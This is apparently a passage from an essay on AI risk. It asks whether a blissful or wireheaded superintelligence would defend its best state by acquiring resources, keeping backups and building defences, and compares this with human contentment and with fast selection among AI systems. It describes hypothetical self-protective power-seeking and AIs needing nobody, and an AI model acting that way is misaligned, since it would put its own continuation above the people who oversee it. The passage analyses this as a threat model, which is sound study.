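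Bostrom's argument extends the problem from reward signals to real pleasure. He argues that a superintelligence without competitors would have uses for more than the computing power needed "to run its mind along with some virtual reality". It could use more resources to run faster and for longer, keep backups and build defences. Even a mind that cared about nothing outside its home planet would have a reason to collect material from other stars if doing so took few enough resources. A mind that wanted to feel wonderful for as long as possible would have the same reason.

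Whether a mind would defend its best state depends largely on whether it wants to repeat that state "for as long as possible". If its utility function gives exact repeats no value, it has no reason to guard the machinery that would run its best hour again, though it might still defend its access to new experiences. The minds most likely to build a fortress are those that value every repeat as much as the first, look far ahead and lose nothing by using more energy. Minds with the first two traits are also the most likely to repeat their best state forever, so the mind Yudkowsky imagines would be among the more dangerous ones if it had the power to act.

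### The comparison with people

Contented people are usually harmless, but the reasons might not apply to a blissful mind. People want many things besides security, expect to die, and depend on others for food and company. Someone with a comfortable home may install a lock and perhaps an alarm, but wouldn't raise an army to protect it. Hendrycks notes that even selfish humans need others to get what they want, whereas AI systems might eventually need nobody.

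Human contentment tends not to last. According to evolutionary models of happiness, this is because fading pleasures once helped people reproduce. A population of competing engineered minds would face similar selection pressure against lasting contentment, though they could stay active without boredom by calculating the value of information.

Selection also acts slowly on people. Bostrom (2009) points out that humanity is not in an evolutionary equilibrium, since people's reproductive instincts and wishes about raising children don't currently maximise fitness. Birth rates have fallen dramatically in rich countries, and evolution takes many generations to change how people tend to behave. People can therefore still spend their lives on films, careers and gardens, even if they have fewer descendants as a result.

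Selection could act much faster on software than on humans. In the earlier example, minds that gave up 1% of their growth for enjoyment fell below 1% of the population after 500 periods. If each period were a human generation of 25 years, that would take 12,500 years. Hendrycks thinks several AI generations might fit into a few minutes. At one generation a minute, 500 would take a little over eight hours.
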